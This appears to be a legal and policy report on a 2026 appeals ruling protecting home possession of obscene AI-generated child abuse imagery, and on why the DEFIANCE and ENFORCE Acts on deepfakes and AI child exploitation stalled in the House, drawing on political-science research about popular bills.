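Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026) predicted that the case would probably reach the Supreme Court. The government ordinarily had 90 days, until November 23, to ask the Court for a hearing, or longer if it sought a rehearing or an extension. No further appeal had been reported by December 5. Prosecutors can meanwhile pursue the three remaining charges. If the defendant is convicted of production, he could appeal and bring the constitutional question back to the appeals court.

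### The ENFORCE Act after *Anderegg*

Congress cannot reverse a constitutional ruling with an ordinary statute, and the ENFORCE Act would leave the possession offense unchanged. In the Seventh Circuit, prosecutors still could not convict someone for keeping an obscene virtual image at home, so the bill's new rules on registration and supervision would not apply in those cases.

Senator Mike Lee of Utah, a sponsor, said in the bill's December 2025 announcement that AI-generated abuse imagery "is not protected speech." That was already too broad, because *Free Speech Coalition* protected virtual images that are not obscene. *Anderegg* has since extended protection to possessing obscene ones at home.

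The bill could still help prosecutors in cases that the ruling affects. When police find virtual images in a home, they now need evidence that the owner made, received or shared them. If that happened more than five years ago, it is generally too late to bring charges. The ENFORCE Act would remove the deadline for future cases, though it could not revive cases whose deadline had already passed. Its longer supervision would not apply to Anderegg, because the Constitution forbids increasing the punishment for a past crime.

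The production charge could still be challenged. Judge Peterson refused to extend *Stanley* to production, but the appeals court did not review that part of his decision. A future defendant could argue that making an image at home for himself, and never showing it to anyone, is hardly different from possessing it. If courts accepted that argument, prosecutors would lose their most useful substitute for the possession charge, along with the stricter rules the bill would attach to production.

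The part of the bill that covers images of real children is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. A child whose face appears in a sexual image can suffer from it, and the image may spread beyond its maker's computer. A defendant could still argue that an image nobody else has seen has not yet harmed the child. The Supreme Court has never ruled on that argument, but its 2002 comment on altered photographs makes the argument unlikely to succeed.

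States face the same constitutional limits. The National Association of Attorneys General reported that at least 30 states had amended their child pornography laws to cover AI-generated material by July 2026. Some require an image to be virtually indistinguishable from a real minor, but that requirement does not by itself make a ban constitutional, because the Supreme Court has held that resemblance to unlawful material is not enough to remove First Amendment protection. Texas has taken a different approach, making it a felony to use a child's image with intent to train AI to produce CSAM. If that image shows a real child, the state can rely on the reasoning in *Ferber*.

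### Should the Supreme Court reconsider?

Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, have called for the Supreme Court to revisit the subject. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argued that the Court in 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated abuse material on the present scale, so its reasoning at least warrants another look. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argued that *Anderegg* shows a need to clarify the principles of both obscenity and child pornography law.

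The strongest reason to reconsider is that realistic AI images can make it harder to rescue children and prosecute offenders. An investigator who finds such an image may not know whether the child in it needs rescuing, and searching for children who do not exist takes time away from helping real victims. A defendant with real abuse images can also claim that AI made them. The burden is already large. NCMEC identified more than 182,000 actionable reports connected with generative AI in 2025, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, although many did not involve virtual images.

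The argument about markets has held up less well for both sides. The Court assumed in 2002 that makers of abuse images would switch to virtual ones if these were realistic enough. Realistic virtual images are now easy to make, yet real abuse continues, partly because many offenders abuse children for reasons other than producing images to sell. But that does not show that virtual images increase abuse. Researchers would need to compare offenders' behavior with and without access to virtual images, and the studies the panel cited did not do this.

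Evan Lenow, president of the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, wants AI-generated child abuse imagery banned whether or not a real child appears in it. In Pathway's *Ruling gives AI-generated child porn a constitutional loophole* (2026), he said that people who make and view these images do so "with the intent of believing they are real." Many people would accept this as a moral judgment, but as a legal argument for punishing private possession it conflicts with *Stanley*, because it makes the crime depend on what a person imagines while looking at a picture.

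Civil libertarians who defend the current legal line argue that the government may punish possession of real CSAM because a child was abused to make it and suffers again when it circulates. If no child was involved, in their view, the remaining justification is that the viewer may have bad thoughts and may someday act on them. The same reasoning could support bans on violent films or extremist books, which also influence some people who commit crimes. A ban based on how images look can also spread too far, as the Court feared when it said the 1996 law could cover films of *Romeo and Juliet*.

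The objection about serious films applies less to Section 1466A, because a serious film is not obscene. Privacy in the home is therefore a better argument for protecting private possession. Enforcing a ban on it means searching people's houses and devices for material that may have harmed nobody, and juries would have to decide whether an invented person looks under 18. Allowing private possession also does limited harm as long as the government can punish making, receiving and sharing the images.

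The evidence in *Anderegg* favors keeping the line, but that conclusion depends on facts that could change. Proof that developers or users seek out new abuse images to train their models would link virtual material to real victims. So would good evidence that people regularly escape conviction for real CSAM because police cannot rule out AI.

If the problem is proving that an image shows a real child, the Court could address it without letting the government ban every virtual image. Justice Thomas suggested in 2002 that the government might be able to regulate a narrow category of lawful images if technology made the laws against real abuse unenforceable. Congress could, for example, ban realistic images but let defendants avoid conviction by showing that no real child was involved. Federal child pornography law already has a defense of this kind for some charges. Someone who generated an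 image might have the records to prove it, but someone who received it from a stranger probably would not.

A House bill, the Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act of 2025, would instead remove that defense. It would let prosecutors convict people over realistic virtual images without proving that the images were obscene, which conflicts much more directly with *Free Speech Coalition* than anything in the ENFORCE Act does. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee in February 2025 and had not advanced by July 2026.

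## Why the House has not voted: the legislative record

The DEFIANCE Act had been held at the desk in the House since January 13 and was still there on December 2, 2026, according to Semblen. The ENFORCE Act passed the Senate on December 16, 2025. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* page still listed it as held at the desk at the end of July 2026, and there is no sign that the House has acted on it since.

Neither bill had advanced in the House when Women Who Tech and Rad Campaign published their poll in August 2026. The House Judiciary Committee had received a separate House version of the DEFIANCE Act in May 2025 and one of the ENFORCE Act in August 2025, but there is no record of a committee vote on either.

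### From optimism to delay

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the first House version of the DEFIANCE Act on March 6, 2024. ProPublica's *H.R.7569* page lists eight cosponsors, four from each party, and no action after the bill went to the Judiciary Committee that day. Ocasio-Cortez later said that limited time had hurt the bill, according to Garcia's *Paris Hilton joins forces with AOC to push for new law*. The Senate passed its version in July 2024, which left the House less than six months to act, with a presidential election during that time.

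That explanation does not work for the current Congress, because the House has had the bill for almost 11 months. In May 2025, advocates expected it to pass easily, according to Axios (2025). In January 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favored the bill but needed a count of the votes, Garcia reported in *AOC’s bill to ban deepfake AI porn passed the Senate*. Also that month, Representative Laurel Lee of Florida, the bill's lead Republican in the House, expected the Judiciary Committee to act soon, according to Roll Call's *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill* (2026).

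By July the committee had not acted on the bill, and its chairman, Jim Jordan of Ohio, told Politico that no action was planned. He called the bill "very important" and said he was talking to Lee about it, but gave no timeline. Wheeler reports in *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It* that Johnson told reporters on July 21 that he supported the bill but was unsure of its status in committee. The Senate-passed bill was at the House desk, not in committee, so Johnson and his fellow leaders could have scheduled a vote on it without waiting for Jordan.

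### Did Republicans want to deny Ocasio-Cortez a win?

The best-known explanation for the delay comes from a July 23 Politico report, in which four unnamed people working closely on the bill said Republican leaders were blocking it because they did not want to give Ocasio-Cortez a major legislative victory. She had told Politico that week that she was not ruling out a 2028 presidential run. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) repeated the claim, relying on the same four anonymous sources.

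People who work on a bill often talk to the leaders' staff and may know why it has stalled, but they usually want it to pass and so have a reason to embarrass whoever is holding it up. The published quotations don't show whether any of the four heard the motive from a Republican leader or inferred it from the lack of progress. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Stall AOC's Paris Hilton-Backed Bill* noted that Republican leaders had not confirmed this motive on the record.

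Lee's comments are more useful because she spoke under her own name and belongs to the House majority. She told Politico she had "growing concern" about the delay and said of the reported motive, "I do not think, on any level, that should be a barrier." She neither confirmed nor dismissed the idea that it was one.

Ocasio-Cortez made the accusation openly in August, saying in TheWrap's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* that people had told her staff a bill could not move because it had her name on it. Her account is secondhand, and it suits the outsider image she presents. She was also describing bills that had passed committee unanimously, and the House version of the DEFIANCE Act has not. Her remark is therefore better evidence of how she thinks leaders treat her bills in general than of what happened to this one.

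The timing only partly fits the theory. Ocasio-Cortez's prospects had grown by July, when a New Hampshire poll put her narrowly first among possible Democratic candidates, with 22%. But by then the bill had been at the desk for six months, and her name was on the House version when Johnson endorsed it in January. Leaders could also have reduced her share of the credit by passing Senator Durbin's Senate bill and letting Lee present it.

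### A blocked and crowded floor

House leaders had trouble passing bills in the summer of 2026. Before debating most major bills, the House must approve a "rule," a resolution that sets the terms of debate. On June 30, 14 conservative Republicans angry about the Senate's inaction on an election bill helped Democrats defeat a rule, and the House left early for its July 4 recess, according to E&E News' *House chaos scrambles agenda*. Blaze Media's *House GOP weds SAVE Act to key funding bill* (2026) reports that leaders won the next such vote, on July 14, by 215 to 211. Two days later, they had to pull a veterans bill when other members rebelled, according to Green's *House GOP leadership pulls VA bill amid House floor turmoil* (2026).

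This turmoil explains little of the delay. The rule defeat stopped business for two weeks, much of which was a recess. Leaders could also have used suspension of the rules, a procedure that needs no separate rule. It allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and passage requires support from two thirds of those voting. The House passed the Take It Down Act this way in April 2025. During an earlier standoff over files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, The Nation noted that the House could still vote on noncontroversial bills, such as one to expand zip codes.

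The House also voted on many other bills. It voted 228 to 190 to pass a bill to deport noncitizens who harm law enforcement animals (Office of House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, *Scalise's Summer Update*, 2026). At the start of December, it passed a permitting reform bill with the support of 46 Democrats (Chastain, *House Passes Permitting Reform Bill With 46 Democrats Joining Republicans*, 2026).

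Leaders' priorities explain the lack of a House vote better than a shortage of time does. Duball (2026) reported that, as of July 21, the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left on the year's calendar. That was a serious obstacle for bills that the House and Senate still had to negotiate, but the DEFIANCE Act needed only a House vote on the text the Senate had already passed, and an afternoon would have been enough. Party leaders who are trying to fund the government and win an election may see little to gain from giving even that much time to another subject.

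Senate-passed bills often sit at the House desk even when no scandal or presidential rivalry is apparent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Calendars, Final* shows that a bill about where certain courts in Texas and California may meet arrived in February 2025 and was still at the desk when that year's session ended. wtfvote.us' *Strengthening Child Exploitation Enforcement Act* page shows that the act, another bill sponsored by Senator Cornyn, reached the House in fall 2025 and was still waiting in May 2026.

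| Bill | Passed the Senate | In the House |
|---|---|---|
| DEFIANCE Act, first version | July 2024 | Lapsed in January 2025 without a vote |
| Court locations in Texas and California | February 2025 | Still at the desk at the end of the 2025 session |
| Take It Down Act | February 2025 | Passed in April 2025 |
| Strengthening Child Exploitation Enforcement Act | September 2025 | Still at the desk in May 2026 |
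| ENFORCE Act | December 2025 | Still at the desk in late July 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act, current version | January 2026 | Still at the desk on December 2, 2026 |

Judging by these six bills, the Take It Down Act looks like the exception, though they are not a representative sample. First lady Melania Trump championed that law, which gave Republican leaders a reason to move quickly. The DEFIANCE Act has not had comparable help from the White House.

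### Objections to the DEFIANCE Act

Some House members may think the DEFIANCE Act is a bad bill. Lee answered concerns about the First Amendment and Section 230 when she spoke to Roll Call in January. In the Senate in 2024, Lummis warned that platforms making good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits. Jordan's talks with Lee could have been about changing the text to address such concerns.

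However, Jordan and Johnson both praised the bill in their reported comments and raised no specific objection. Semblen, which looks for members' own statements, found none opposing the bill from either chamber. That silence doesn't prove that everyone agrees, because members who dislike a popular bill have good reason to keep quiet if they expect their leaders not to schedule it. But there is little evidence that a dispute over the text is causing the delay.

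Republican leaders could have held a vote and did not. It is plausible that they wanted to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory, but there is little evidence of this. If they simply considered the bill a low priority, that would be enough to explain the delay. Both explanations could be true, since leaders are less likely to make time for a bill when an opponent would get much of the credit.

### The ENFORCE Act

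House leaders do not appear to have given any public reason for the delay to the ENFORCE Act. Ocasio-Cortez's ambitions can hardly explain it, because three of the bill's four Senate sponsors are Republicans, and Representative Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, introduced the House version with one colleague from each party, according to Bill Sponsor's *Enhancing Necessary Federal Offenses Regarding Child Exploitation Act* (2025). Both bills were stalled at the same point in the House for most of 2026, although only the DEFIANCE Act offered her a victory. This is the best reason to doubt that she fully explains the DEFIANCE Act's delay either.

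There is no sign that House leaders have raised the ENFORCE Act's apparent drafting mistake about pretrial detention, though it would be a good reason to hold the bill for correction. The *Anderegg* ruling might also make lawmakers cautious, but it came in August, after the bill had been at the desk for eight months.

### Cosponsors and endorsements

According to UA.News, the House version of the DEFIANCE Act had 70 cosponsors by November, 35 from each party. It had nearly 60 in July, and the 2024 version had eight. Early cosponsors listed by the U.S. Congress included Republicans Nancy Mace and Mike Lawler and Democrats Jamie Raskin and Ted Lieu.

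The 70 cosponsors are only 16% of the House, but many members vote for bills they never cosponsored. Semblen found eight of 533 serving members of Congress on record in support, but it counted only those whose own words it could quote, which leaves out most of the cosponsors.

The Sexual Violence Prevention Association counted 117 endorsements of the bill, including those of Microsoft and Snap. OpenAI also endorsed it in June 2026. OpenAI's support matters more than a typical technology company's because it makes image generators and would have reason to worry if it expected the bill to make it liable for its users' requests. The endorsement doesn't settle how courts would read the bill, but it weakens the claim that the technology industry as a whole fears it.

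Supporters could try to force a vote with a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor against the leaders' wishes if 218 members sign it. By late 2025, members had reached that number five times under Johnson, more than in the previous 30 years combined, according to a Politico article quoted by Claremont McKenna College. Democrats hold more than 200 seats, so they would need only some of the 35 Republican cosponsors to sign. But signing would mean publicly defying the party's leaders, which is much riskier for a Republican than cosponsoring a popular bill. Coverage of the DEFIANCE Act does not mention such a petition, and the waiting periods would make one hard to complete before January.

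### The November appeal and the next Congress

On November 17, Paris Hilton stood with Ocasio-Cortez and Lee outside the Capitol and addressed Johnson, Scalise and Jordan by name: "You have the power to move this legislation forward." Johnson's office did not respond when CBS News asked why the bill had stalled. Ocasio-Cortez said its advocates had been talking to the White House and were "very optimistic" about President Trump's openness to it, though this is only her side's account of private talks. Trump's support could change Republican leaders' minds faster than anything else. If the House passed the Senate's text before the end of this Congress, the bill would go straight to Trump.

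If the House does not vote by January 3, 2027, both bills lapse and their sponsors must start again in both chambers. Democrats will then control the House, and Jordan will become minority leader. Lee said she had "every confidence" that the DEFIANCE Act would pass in this Congress or early in the next, according to The National Memo's *Does Her 'Watershed' Fox News Hit Signal AOC Will Run For President?*. The change of control improves the bill's chances in the House because Democratic leaders would have no reason to deny their own member a victory, and Raskin, the Judiciary Committee's top Democrat in this Congress, already supports it.

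The bill may now be harder to pass in the Senate than in the House. Durbin is retiring, and his Republican partner on the bill, Lindsey Graham, died in July, according to Fox News' *Bipartisan push to sue AI companies over deepfake images*. New sponsors would have to win unanimous consent again, which any one senator can block, or persuade Senate leaders to schedule floor time for the bill.

The ENFORCE Act will lose its lead sponsor too, because Cornyn lost his primary. Its other three Senate sponsors can reintroduce it, but a Democratic House may look at it more critically. Democrats on the Judiciary Committee have often opposed mandatory minimum sentences, and the bill would extend one to more defendants. Reintroducing the bill would at least let the sponsors correct the drafting mistake.

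### What research says about popular bills

Political scientists have found that majority support often fails to produce a law. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Even when about 80% of the public favored a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time. By that standard, a popular bill's failure to pass in under three years is unremarkable. The public has also gotten part of what it wanted through the Take It Down Act, which largely enacted the ban on distribution that voters in the Maryland survey had favored 15 months earlier.

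Paul Burstein's 2003 review, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, also concluded that opinion affects policy more when an issue is important to the public. *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012), compared opinion with state law on 39 policies and found that the law matched the majority's view only about half the time, though more often on prominent issues. A legislator who ignores a majority on a prominent issue risks losing votes, but few voters will notice when a bill is held at the House desk.

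Pollsters have seldom asked people to rank sexual deepfakes against issues like the cost of living or health care, so the results don't show whether House leaders would face political consequences for further delay. People can want a right to sue without ever asking how their representative would vote on it.

Research also makes the reported motive for blocking the DEFIANCE Act more believable, though it can't confirm that motive. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), the political scientist Frances Lee found that the Senate's parties often fought over questions with little ideological content, partly because each wanted to make the other look bad. Denying credit to a rival would fit that pattern. It also carries the least political risk on an issue that few voters follow, so Hilton's appeals to named leaders make some strategic sense, even though they had not produced a vote by early December.
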